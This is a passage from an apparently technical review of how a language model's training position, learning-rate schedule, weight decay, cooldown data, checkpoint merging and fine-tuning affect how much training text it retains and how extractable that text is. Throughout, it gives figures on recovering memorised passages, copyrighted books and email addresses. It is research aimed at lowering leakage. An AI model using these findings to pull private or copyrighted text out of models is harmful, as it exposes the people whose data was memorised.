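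To account for drift, they multiply the coefficients by a term that grows with the fraction of the run completed:

predicted curve = 1 − c(t)^p × t^m

A value of 1 means the text was forgotten, and lower values mean it was retained better. The term c(t) is the rescaled coefficient from the weighted average. They set p to 0.5 because changing it made little difference, and fitted m to the measured curves. A larger m keeps the curve near 1 for longer before it dips. In the worked example with linear decay, an m of 1 would move the lowest point from 45% to about 73% of the run, and an m of 3 would move it to about 86%.

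The clearest evidence for drift comes from two models with 3.9 billion weights. They had the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so their coefficients were identical. One started from random weights and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's curve followed the coefficients almost from the start of the new run, whereas the fresh model's curve did so only near the end. Drift can explain this difference, because a pretrained model changes much less during further training, but shrinking alone cannot.

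The fitted formula works well on models it was not fitted to. Bergsma and colleagues estimated how m depends on τ and on tokens per weight from their smallest models, with 111 million weights. They then predicted the curves of larger models, and the average correlation between predicted and measured curves was about 0.98. When they used a single value of m for all runs, the correlation at 610 million weights was 0.84. These correlations measure only the shape of the curves, so the formula predicts where a model retains text best but not by how much its loss falls there. The power of t was chosen to fit the data and does not follow from the simplified model.

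Hubble left open whether forgetting depends on the number of later updates or on the fraction of the run that remains. Drift also helps to answer this, and on this account both matter. With fixed optimiser settings, the shrinking depends on the number of later steps and their learning rates, so text from a given point in the run loses more in a longer run. Drift appears to depend mainly on the fraction of the run completed, since the same fit worked for models of very different sizes and run lengths.

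### How much forgetting is due to weight decay?

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) also connects forgetting with shrinkage. It defines cumulative weight decay as the product of the shrinkage factors from later steps, and argues that a model should have forgotten an example by the time this product approaches zero. However, the product tracks only the direct contribution of an update. The update also affects the weights that later updates start from, so an indirect effect may remain after the direct contribution has gone.

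Forgetting can also occur without weight decay. If λ is zero, earlier updates do not shrink and each update's weight is proportional to its learning rate, so at a constant learning rate every update would count equally. Yet Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a clear trace of recency in a model fine-tuned with no weight decay and a constant learning rate, which drift could explain. In the Cerebras experiments, curves from runs without weight decay closely resembled those from runs with very little.

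A low learning rate late in the run slows both processes because the weights shrink less and move less. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) proposes an optimiser with a longer memory and tracks the loss on individual batches. Models trained with either AdamW or the new optimiser forgot batches more slowly near the end of training. The authors suggest that the falling learning rate may be the main influence on how well a model remembers a batch.

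Higher weight decay does not necessarily protect text as a whole. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that it reduced overfitting on the training data in models with up to 4 billion weights. In Bergsma and colleagues' re-evaluation curves, however, the total area of the dip changed little with the timescale τ. A shorter timescale made the dip narrower and deeper, so the model forgot older text more completely but retained recent text better. The results may be compatible because the two studies used different baselines. Bergsma and colleagues measured the dip from the highest point of the same curve. If higher weight decay brought the whole curve closer to the loss on unseen text, overfitting could fall while the area of the dip stayed the same.

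The dip was shallower when models of the same size trained on more tokens, and at very large batch sizes, where a single text contributes little to each update. The batch-size result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that Pythia models reproduced shorter stretches of a new passage when the passage was in a larger batch.

### Placing selected data in each tenth of the run

If a model retains data from some parts of training better than others, developers should be able to use their best data more effectively by placing it in those parts. Bergsma and colleagues tested this on models with 610 million weights, each trained on 50 billion tokens without repetition. Of these, 45 billion came from a general mixture with no GitHub code, and the other 5 billion came from a mixture that was 30% GitHub code. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, placing the code-rich data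 in a different tenth of the run each time, and then measured the loss on unseen text from the code-rich mixture.

The experiments used three learning-rate schedules: linear decay to zero, linear decay to a tenth of the peak, and a step schedule that held the rate constant until 70% of the run and then cut it to a hundredth. Under all three, placing the code in the tenth of the run where the re-evaluation curve was lowest gave the best result. Only this placement beat mixing code and general text evenly throughout the run. The loss on general text worsened most when code displaced general text at the lowest point of the curve.

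In the runs with a step schedule, the lowest point came before the learning rate dropped for the final 30% of training, as the averaging formula predicts. After the drop, each update is a hundredth of its former size and the weights hardly shrink. With τ at 0.3, an update just before the drop counts about a hundred times as much as one at the end of training, and an update a quarter of the way through counts about 22 times as much. Drift reduces the value of earlier updates, but there is little drift after the drop.

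The loss on new batches fell quickly once the learning rate had dropped, but *Straight to Zero* attributes most of that improvement to averaging out noise in earlier updates. A fast-falling training loss therefore does not mean that the model is storing much of the current batch, or that this phase is the best time to show it important text.

When the learning rate decayed to zero, the last tenth was still the best of the ten positions, even though the re-evaluation curve turned upwards within it. That upturn suggested that a smaller block of data might do better slightly earlier. To test this, the researchers trained the pretrained model of 3.9 billion weights on another 18 billion tokens, again decaying the learning rate to zero. They inserted 1.3 billion tokens of a maths-rich mixture either from step 1,980 of 3,303 or in the last 234 steps. The earlier position gave a lower loss on unseen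 mathematical text at all three peak learning rates they tried.

Other teams' experiments also suggest that the value of late data depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a cosine schedule with one that holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it over the last 10%. Adding more curated data in that last 10% improved benchmark scores under the second schedule but slightly reduced them under the cosine schedule, whose rate was already low by then. Luo et al. (2026), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, reach a similar conclusion from models with 1.5 billion weights trained on 30 billion tokens.

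These placement results concern how well a model applies what it learns to new text, not how well it remembers its training texts. The two differed in the experiment with mathematical data, where the highest learning rate gave the lowest loss on the inserted training texts but the highest loss on unseen mathematics. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised more and learned fewer general patterns. They also found that the loss on the inserted texts closely followed the re-evaluation curve for ordinary data at the same positions, so the curve seems to describe retention of specialised text too, at least for this kind of data.

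### Why Llama 3 405B gained nothing from its last-minute data

Meta's developers added the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, to the cooldown of two Llama 3 models. The model with 8 billion weights did much better on the GSM8K test questions, but the one with 405 billion weights hardly improved. Meta attributed this to the larger model already reasoning well enough not to need specific practice.

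Bergsma and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the length of the cooldown. For the 405-billion-weight model, the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which is only about three steps at 16 million tokens per batch. That starting rate was a hundredth of the peak, so the three updates together amounted to at most 3% of one update at the peak rate. Their coefficients were close to zero, so the model could have retained almost nothing from the data.

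The arithmetic is correct for the released model but may not apply to the GSM8K test. That test must have been a separate run, because Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the released model's cooldown data. Meta did not report the run's length. In its other tests of new data, which used a half-trained 8-billion-weight model, the cooldown lasted 40 billion tokens. If the GSM8K test also ran for longer than 40 million tokens, Meta's explanation becomes more plausible. Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain any published model to check their own explanation.

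In OLMo 2 13B, a more typical case, the developers used selected data for the last 5.7% of training, and the predicted re-evaluation curve has a narrow valley in about the same place. By this account, a cooldown of normal length includes the batches that the model retains best, even if the model retains little from the last few steps.

### What this implies for exposure

The batches a model retains best often come late in training, but they aren't always the last ones. If the learning rate stays well above zero until the end, as in Hubble's runs, the final batches are likely to be the most exposed. *Straight to Zero* found that models trained with a constant rate, or with decay to a tenth of the peak, fitted the last batches unusually closely. When the rate decayed to zero, the model best fitted batches from slightly earlier. If the learning rate drops sharply during training, the most exposed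 text may be what the model saw just before the drop, even if a large part of the run remains.

Applying these results to extraction is an inference, because Bergsma and colleagues measured average loss and did not test whether their models could recite anything. It is reasonable to expect more extractable text from the part of the run where loss is lowest, but the average may not reflect what happens to the few passages that a model can recite. Many of these passages occur repeatedly, so each has several positions in the run and several coefficients that contribute to the final weights. A direct test would repeat a run with a step schedule, inserting the same passages into a different tenth each time, and then prompt the finished models for them. If the inference is correct, passages inserted just before the learning rate drops should be easier to extract than those inserted at the end.

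The curves support the earlier advice to put sensitive text near the start, where the models' loss was close to that on unseen text. They also show why a rule based only on distance from the end could mislead a developer. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that developers might place unwanted text away from the curve's lowest point, which they can estimate before training from the planned learning rates, weight decay and batch size. In theory, a developer could even choose a schedule that flattens the curve, so that no position is retained better than another. But the learning rate would have to fall very steeply to offset drift, and such schedules have produced worse models in earlier experiments.

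## Cooldown data, merged checkpoints and later fine-tuning

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a short paper from an ICLR 2026 workshop, reports extraction tests on checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B from pretraining, cooldown and merging, the step in which developers average the weights of several models. Cooldown data was significantly more extractable than earlier data, although the model had seen it fewer times in total. Training data was often easier to extract from merged models than from any of the models that went into them, even though the merged models' loss suggested less overfitting.

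The paper's abstract reports these results without prompts, sample sizes or extraction rates, so it gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and it doesn't establish that position caused the difference.

### What else is different about cooldown data

The sources selected for a cooldown mixture may be easier to predict than ordinary web text. Developers may also use a favoured source both before and during cooldown, as they did with Wikipedia in OLMo 2 1B, so the model may have already seen a page before cooldown begins. The learning rate is also low and still falling during cooldown, which changes how much of each batch the model retains.

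In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied position within the cooldown while avoiding the problem of selection. They repeated the official cooldown of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 steps while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document chosen at random from each of the 7,814 pairs. The control was the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order except for the insertions. They measured the effect of an insertion as the difference in the document's log-likelihood between the two runs, minus the same difference for its held-out partner.

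For previously unseen documents inserted once, the average effect at the end of the cooldown was 0.022 per token. Spread evenly over a 50-token suffix, that would make the suffix about three times as likely, which matters mainly for passages already near the extraction threshold. The final effect depended very little on where in the cooldown the document had been:

| Position of the copy | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
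|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

The late documents produced smaller updates because the learning rate was lower, but the model had less time to forget them, and the two influences nearly cancelled. Over the first 90% of the cooldown, documents placed later had a slightly larger final effect, with a total rise of about 0.008. The last documents fell below that trend, so the model probably best retained text it saw somewhat before the end. Bergsma and colleagues found the same in their runs with decay to zero. Banaei and colleagues warn that the cancellation depends on this learning-rate schedule.

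The experiment also shows how much selection could distort a comparison between cooldown data and earlier data. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from papers on arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints. arXiv papers that the model never saw gained 0.042 per token over the control run, and inserted papers gained only a further 0.023. Training on one source evidently improves prediction of other text from that source. A real cooldown shifts much more of the data towards selected sources, so passages from those sources could become easier to complete whether or not the model has seen them.

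The effect also grew almost in proportion to the number of copies when arXiv papers were inserted up to 32 times, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.080 for four and 0.726 for 32. If developers repeat a small, high-quality source several times during the cooldown, the repetition could account for much of its extra exposure.

Researchers could help separate the effect of data selection from that of position in training with fairly little effort. They could test extraction on texts from the last few thousand steps before the cooldown and the first few thousand steps after it begins. Position and learning rate barely change across this boundary, but the choice of data changes abruptly. A jump in extraction there, relative to unseen texts from each source, would therefore point to selection or repetition.

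A more complete experiment would run the cooldown twice from the same checkpoint with the same schedule, once on the selected mixture and once on ordinary pretraining text. Both runs would include the same randomly chosen passages, each inserted once. A difference in how well the two models reproduce the passages would show the effect of the surrounding data. Inserting the passages well before an ordinary-text cooldown, rather than during it, would show the combined effect of position and learning rate.

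*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, mentions a possible primacy effect, the opposite of a recency effect, in books from Project Gutenberg. Texts from the first 9 trillion tokens of training seemed more strongly memorised than texts from between 9 and 12 trillion. But the developers used a training loss that skips selected tokens to prevent verbatim memorisation, and verbatim recall stayed at the level of unseen text. There was so little memorisation to compare that the result is weak evidence about models trained in the usual way.

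### Why a merged model might leak more

Merging checkpoints is common in large training runs. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the base model that NVIDIA's developers chose for further training was an average of checkpoints from a 500-billion-token window. In *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) averaged checkpoints from their own training run of a 2-billion-weight model. This raised the model's average benchmark accuracy by up to 1.8 percentage points while the learning rate was constant, but by only 0.1 to 0.5 points once the rate was decaying. By then the checkpoints were too similar for averaging to help much.

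Averaging checkpoints from a single run should make the latest text less exposed, because each checkpoint contains only the updates made before it. In a plain average of ten checkpoints, an update made between the ninth and the tenth is present only in the tenth, so it shrinks to a tenth of its original size, while updates made before the first checkpoint keep their full size. A falling learning rate also shrinks recent updates in much the same way.

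The OLMo 2 developers instead merged models from separate cooldown runs that started from the same checkpoint. If every run includes a passage, averaging the models does not dilute the passage's effect in this way, and may even remove errors that only one model makes.

Suppose three models each fail to recite a passage because of one token, a different one for each model. Where one model fails, it gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7, while the other two give the correct token 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. Averaging the three models' log-odds gives the correct token a probability of 0.57. The correct token now ranks first at all three positions, so greedy decoding reproduces the passage, which none of the models could do alone. Averaging the weights of closely related models often gives results similar to averaging their predictions, although the two are not equivalent.

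The merged model could also become slightly less certain of tokens that already ranked first. That would raise its loss on the passage without changing the greedy output, which would fit the combination of weaker overfitting and higher extractability in OLMo 2 13B. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is correct, merging should increase greedy extraction more than the probability of the whole suffix. Tests on matched controls would also be needed to rule out that merged models are simply better at predicting text.

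The effect of merging also depends on what the other models have learned. *Cheap Forgetting* averaged a fine-tuned model with its base model, which had never seen the planted numbers, and extraction fell from 97% to zero. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that long fine-tuning worsened merges of models trained for different tasks. The paper attributes this to each model memorising difficult examples through idiosyncratic updates that interfere with one another. The cooldown runs of OLMo 2 share far more of their training than those models do. Merging does not erase the trace of training order, since the test that Potts describes still works on merged models.

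### Code models after further training

Most people use models that were trained further after the cooldown. If this training overwrites the most recent text first, data seen late in pretraining might no longer be more exposed by the time the model is released. Two studies of code models measured how much pretraining text remains extractable, but neither recorded when in pretraining that text appeared.

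Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, tested CodeGen, a family of models that its developers trained in three stages. They started with the Pile, continued with code in several programming languages, and finished with Python alone. The researchers prompted the model from each stage with 50 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50. One set of 1,000 passages came from the Pile and another from Python files on GitHub. The results for the models with about 2 billion weights were:

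| Last training stage | Pile passages extracted | Python passages extracted |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 58% | 8% |
| Several programming languages | 31% | 20% |
| Python | 20% | 30% |

The share of Pile passages completed by the 16-billion-weight models fell even more, from 78% to 35% and then 22%. These rates don't apply to ordinary text, because every Pile passage had at least five copies and a GPT-Neo model had already reproduced its ending from a longer prompt. But few of the matches can be due to chance, since GPT-2 models, which were not trained on the Pile, completed at most 1.8% of the passages.

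The rise for Python is harder to interpret because the researchers chose passages that the final 2-billion-parameter model could complete from a 100-token prompt, which favours that model over its predecessors. Leybzon and Kervadec's spike at the last OLMo checkpoint came from the same kind of selection. The Pile passages do not have this problem, because the researchers chose them without using CodeGen.

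In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned StarCoder2, another family of code models, for three epochs on 20,000 Java files. They tested it on 1,000 Java passages from its pretraining data, each with more than three copies. With a 100-token prefix, the 15-billion-weight model reproduced 45.5% of the passages before fine-tuning and 15.5% afterwards. This is a fall of 30 percentage points, or about two-thirds of what had been extractable, although the paper describes it as a loss of 30%. Lengthening the prefix to 250 tokens raised the fine-tuned model's rate to 23.5%, compared with 54.9% for the original.

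Almost all of the decline happened in the first epoch. In the 7-billion-weight model, extraction fell from 39.5% to 1.5% after one epoch, then rose to 11.0% after the second and 11.6% after the third. The fine-tuning data excluded the tested passages, so the model is unlikely to have relearned them. Some must have remained in the weights after the first epoch, even though the prefix test did not extract them.

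### Text that fine-tuning hides

Evidence from copyrighted books suggests that fine-tuning can hide much memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a book's words that a model reproduced in matching runs of at least five words. This share reached 92% for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, but was between 10.5% and 24.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Further fine-tuning that did not include the tested books raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

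Five matching words are much weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact 50-token suffix, because some short matches occur by chance. But in the study's controls, the share of text matched by chance was well below the shares recovered, and other fine-tuned models in the study produced single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. The text of the books must have been in the weights before fine-tuning, so a low extraction rate after instruction tuning does not show that a model has forgotten its pretraining text.

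Banaei and colleagues provide the closest evidence on late-seen data, because they inserted all of their documents during the cooldown. They then applied the official OLMo 2 1B post-training sequence to both the model with the insertions and its control. The sequence consists of supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The average effect of a single exposure fell to 70% of its value before post-training after supervised fine-tuning, recovered to 90% after preference training, and was 89% after reinforcement learning.

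The effects on individual documents changed considerably, which the average does not show. The effects for individual pairs at the end of the cooldown had a correlation of only 0.32 with those at the end of post-training. The chance that a random inserted document scored above a random held-out one, with the control model as a reference, fell from 77% to 70%. The model therefore still showed traces of its late data overall, but not always for the same documents. These figures measure likelihood, and the extraction rate for the same documents could have fallen much further.

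The difference between likelihood and recitation may also explain why fine-tuning seems so destructive in the code studies and much less so elsewhere. One wrong token makes an exact-match test fail, whereas a model can answer a question in many ways. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their versions before further training. It counted the benchmark questions that a model had answered correctly before but not afterwards, with an adjustment for guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and merging did not reliably prevent it.

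### Does recency matter within post-training?

Models can memorise fine-tuning data. After three epochs, StarCoder2 15B reproduced 60.9% of the fine-tuning passages with more than three copies. It had already reproduced 30.0% of them before fine-tuning, so only about half of the final figure is evidence of memorisation during fine-tuning. For passages that occurred once in the fine-tuning files, the rate rose by only about five percentage points, to 7.5%. These figures show the effect of repetition and further epochs, but not whether data in the last batches of fine-tuning is more exposed than data in the first.

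Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a trace of the order of fine-tuning stages in a model's activations, but the trace also depended on the amount of training. When they trained on one stage's data for 15 epochs instead of five, its position moved further towards the recent end. A text that looks recent by this measure may therefore just be one the model trained on more.

A model's earlier familiarity with a text also affects how well it retains that text through later training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) further trained the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B on chemistry text. Instruction examples that the base model had already predicted well were forgotten about four times less than unfamiliar ones, even when the instruction-tuned model had predicted both equally well. This part of the study is observational, and examples with a low loss may differ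 in other ways, such as being more formulaic. Still, it suggests that when a text appears in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the date of its last appearance is not enough to predict how well the model will retain it.

Reinforcement learning trains a model less directly to memorise particular texts. The model usually generates its own answers and learns to make the rewarded ones more probable, so it is not trained to predict a fixed document token by token. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning led to less memorisation than instruction tuning for the same amount of computation. It also notes that post-training often excludes part of the prompt from the loss. Salerno and colleagues cite a code-completion study in which the model retained memorised pretraining text after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but memorised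 much less of the data used in that stage.

None of these studies placed the same texts early in one post-training run and late in another and then tried to extract them. Such an experiment would need to show the model each text the same number of times in both runs, and test instruction tuning and reinforcement learning separately. Without it, the recency effect in pretraining is weak grounds for predicting which post-training examples are easiest to extract.

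## Why later training overwrites some memorised texts and spares others

Models forget some texts much faster than others, a difference that average forgetting curves don't show. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, showed models a set of examples a few times and then trained them on new ones. Recall of the original examples dropped sharply over the first ten updates and more slowly after that. Yet after 100,000 updates, the models still recalled some of them almost perfectly. Weight decay can't explain why those examples survived, because it shrinks everything the model learned at a given step by the same proportion. The difference must come from how later updates affect each text.

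### How training texts interfere with one another

A model uses the same weights for all texts, so an update that improves its prediction of one text can worsen its prediction of another. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured this in models with 14 to 472 million weights. They compared the net change in loss between two checkpoints with the sum of the changes on individual tokens, ignoring their direction:

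interference = 1 − |sum of changes| / sum of |changes|

Interference is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the increases and decreases cancel exactly. After roughly 5,000 steps, the overall loss began to fall much more slowly, and around that time interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, loss rises by 0.95 on some tokens for every 1.05 it falls on others. Mircea and colleagues attribute the rise in interference to the gradients of different tokens increasingly opposing each other. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. After the slowdown, interference was weaker in larger models.

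In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a small model on data in which one story recurred every 40 steps. The model's loss on the story fell at each exposure and rose again before the next, and these swings were still large late in training. The swings were smaller in a modified model where some neurons were active only for certain texts, so that other texts updated those neurons less often. This is causal evidence that updates on other texts drive the forgetting.

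Later training can also restore memorised text. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that models stopped reproducing some email addresses, then reproduced them again after training on data that shared token sequences with those addresses.

### Splitting a change in loss into its causes

Explaining why some texts survive requires measuring how much each part of an update helps or harms a particular text. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *ExPLAIND*. They proved that a change in a model's output during training with AdamW can be split exactly into contributions from individual training examples and from weight decay. In tests on three small networks, the formula reproduced all of the networks' decisions with 100 intermediate points per training step.

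Several of the same researchers applied the method to Pythia in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. At each step, the change in a text's loss is the sum of four contributions: from the text itself if it is in the batch, from the other texts in the batch, from weight decay, and from the momentum left by earlier batches. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

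change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the text's gradient, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. It measures how strongly the text's loss changes as the weights move. Update size is how far this part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that would lower the text's loss fastest. It is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

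In an invented example, a text with a sensitivity of 5 appears in one batch, and the model then trains on other data:

| Source of the update | Update size | Alignment | Change in the text's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself, once | 0.002 | 0.35 | −0.0035 |
| Other data, at each later step | 0.02 | −0.001 | +0.0001 |

The alignment with other data is almost zero, but it would still undo the whole gain in 35 steps if nothing else changed. If the alignment were exactly zero, the weights would move just as far, but the model would lose none of its memorisation of the text. A memorised text can therefore survive large changes to the weights, provided that those changes are at right angles to the direction that makes the model more likely to produce the text.

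### Repeated and rare texts in Pythia

The researchers studied six Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model they chose 128 passages of 64 tokens, in four groups of 32. Two groups contained passages that the finished model was known to complete when given the first 32 tokens, and the other two were controls that it did not complete. Each pair had one group whose continuations occurred up to five times in the dataset and one whose continuations occurred more often. The researchers filtered out code, long runs of digits and repetitive text.

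In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divided Pythia's memorised sequences into "recitation" of text with at least six copies, "reconstruction" of simple patterns, and "recollection" of everything else. They set the threshold at six because the model's perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, best separated memorised from unmemorised sequences at that number of copies. Rare text made up only 4.49% of the memorised sequences in the smallest model and 11.34% in the largest.

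*Don't Forget!* reports the following values for Pythia 1B over most of training:

| Group | Alignment with the text's own update | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, more than five copies | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and increasingly so |
| Memorised, up to five copies | About 0.25 | Close to zero |
| Controls, both groups | About 0.18 | Close to zero |

A text's alignment with its own update is always positive, because training on a text lowers its loss. It stays below 1 because AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight and so changes the gradient's direction. The higher values for memorised texts mean that an update of a given size lowers their loss more efficiently.

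For the first 128 steps, other data helped the model to predict the repeated texts, presumably because the model was learning basic features of language that all texts share. From step 256 onwards, updates on other data made the model forget these texts, raising the loss on them, and the effect strengthened until the end of training. It was concentrated in the lowest layers, where the loss on these texts was also most sensitive to changes. Weight decay also worked against the repeated texts in those layers, but had much less effect on the rare ones.

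The researchers conclude that other data constantly overwrites repeated texts, so it takes further copies to restore them. They think rare memorised texts lie in a part of the weight space that other updates mostly don't change. The overwriting was weaker in larger models. This fits Mircea and colleagues' finding that larger models have less interference, and would help explain why larger models forget less.

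An experiment with invented facts also suggests that a memory built from identical copies fades faster than one built from paraphrases. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining OLMo 7B and inserted short passages ten times, 100 steps apart. Some passages were repeated verbatim and others were paraphrased. The identical copies raised the probability of the facts more, but a larger share of that gain then faded. About 2,000 steps into the experiment, the two methods had left similar gains.

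### Do rare texts really escape interference?

Part of the contrast between repeated and rare texts follows from arithmetic rather than from how the model stores them. Each copy of a repeated text lowers its loss, so if the loss is roughly stable, as it was for most of the run, other influences must be raising it by the same amount. A rare text has few copies to lower its loss, so if its loss is stable, the other influences must nearly cancel. An alignment close to zero therefore confirms that rare texts last without renewal, but it doesn't explain why. The unmemorised controls also had values near zero, probably because the model had little memory of them to lose.

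The rare group is also affected by selection, because it contains only texts that the finished model can reproduce. It therefore excludes any rare text that later training erased. Carlini and colleagues found that most rare texts never become extractable.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, avoided this selection by inserting texts themselves. They added a batch of 4,096 strings of random tokens, with between 1 and 100 copies of each, to the training of a language model with 110 million weights. The strings with more copies were easier to detect afterwards and took longer to fade, but all of them became about as hard to identify as unseen strings within 10,000 steps. This result can be consistent with the Pythia study's, although the two seem at first to conflict. More copies of a text make a stronger memory that takes longer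 to disappear, but a text with few copies must be unusually durable if a finished model can still recite it.

Some memorised texts may survive later training because of where the model stores them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, examined the MLP layers of OLMo 2 7B. They ranked directions in the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the average loss on ordinary text bends as the weights move along each direction. Memorised passages relied more on low-curvature directions than ordinary text did. In one late layer, they activated the bottom half of the ranking 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. Removing low-curvature directions suppressed recitation. If most data hardly depends on these directions, further training on it should also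 change them little.

This supports the idea that a model can store text where later updates are less likely to overwrite it, but it doesn't show that rare texts are stored there. Merullo and colleagues did not separate rare from repeated passages, and repeated text usually makes up most of any sample of memorised text. AdamW also enlarges the updates to weights whose recent gradients have been small, so later training may still change a direction that matters little to other data.

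Another possibility is that training on similar texts helps preserve the rare ones. Prashanth and colleagues noticed that many of the rare texts were legal or religious passages, which one would expect to be common in the corpus. They suspect that the model had memorised small differences between versions, such as the wording of a translation or the numbering of a clause. Training on other versions would then maintain most of the passage but disturb the few tokens that differ. These helpful and harmful effects could average out to an alignment near zero even if the model doesn't store the rare texts separately. A private letter, which has no near-copies, would not get this support.

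### What follows for training position

If the researchers' interpretation is right, recency should matter most for texts that a model remembers only while it keeps seeing copies of them. Once the copies stop appearing, training on other data continues to overwrite the model's memory of those texts. This matches Hubble's forgetting curves, in which memorisation of texts with 256 copies began to fade as soon as the insertions ended. In a shuffled corpus, copies seldom stop appearing, so the effect is harder to see.

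A rare text's position in the training data should matter less if the text is stored where later updates do not interfere with it. Such a text could remain extractable even if it appeared only near the start of training. Both predictions are inferences, because the researchers compared texts by number of copies and by whether the finished model had memorised them, but did not vary the position of any text.

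The second prediction also applies only to the few texts that last. Lesci and colleagues found that the average text in Pythia lost most of its initial gain, and nobody can yet predict which texts will be exceptions. Biderman and colleagues list predicting which sequences a model will memorise as an open problem, and argue that knowing how often and how recently a text appeared is not enough to solve it. Putting sensitive text early in training should therefore lower the average risk, but may do little for the texts most likely to leak.

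Researchers could test directly whether models retain rare text, because the lists of memorised Pythia sequences, their copy counts and the training order are all public. They could take the memorised sequences that occurred exactly once and look up when the model saw them. If memories of rare text last, these sequences should be spread fairly evenly over the training run. A cluster near the end would mean that most such memories fade and that the final model contains mainly the recent ones. Researchers would also have to exclude sequences with near-copies in the training data, which would otherwise make the distribution look more even than it is.

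### Memorisation that appears before the exposure

Much of the memorisation studied in *Don't Forget!* seems to happen very early in training. In Pythia 1B, the loss on repeated memorised texts diverged from the loss on the controls after 256 steps, and the loss on rare memorised texts diverged after about 1,000. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised continuations, nearly twice the share for the controls. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. *Don't Forget!* concludes that memorisation develops alongside general language ability, and that later training mostly refines and maintains existing memories.

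Exposure cannot explain most of this for the rare texts. After 1,000 steps, the model had seen only about 1% of the deduplicated data. By then, a text with five randomly scattered copies had about a 5% chance of having appeared, and a text with one copy had about a 1% chance. If the group already had a lower loss than the controls, its texts must have been easier to predict or have resembled others in the data. The controls were not matched for predictability, and they all came from the end of the training order, whereas the memorised texts could come from any part of it.

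Prashanth and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, the share of rare texts among memorised sequences kept rising until about 86% of the way through training. Early checkpoints can therefore show which texts a model is likely to memorise before it has memorised them.

The researchers tested this forecast by training a simple linear classifier to tell memorised texts from controls, using measurements from a single checkpoint. At step 10,000 of Pythia 1B, the classifier correctly labelled 84.4% of held-out texts using the loss alone, and 90.6% when the alignments, sensitivity and update size were added. In Pythia 6.9B the gain was larger, from 77.3% to 88.3%, because the bigger model also predicted the controls well and the loss separated the groups less clearly.

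The improvement in Pythia 1B is eight more correct answers out of 128 texts. Half of those texts were memorised, which makes the task much easier than searching a real corpus. If one sequence in a hundred were memorised and the classifier were right 90.6% of the time for both kinds, only about 9% of the sequences it flagged would be memorised. The researchers also acknowledge that taking the measurements for an entire training set would require far too much computation.

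### Removing memorised text by zeroing weights

The researchers also checked whether the weights their method identified were necessary for recitation. They added up each weight's contribution to the memorised texts up to a given checkpoint, then set the highest-scoring weights in the final Pythia 1B to zero. With scores up to step 2,000, zeroing 0.02% of the weights removed nearly all exact recitation. With scores from later checkpoints, zeroing 0.002%, or roughly 20,000 of the billion weights, was enough. The smaller interventions raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. Similar interventions worked in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. These figures exclude the input embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token, because zeroing those damaged general prediction as much as recitation.

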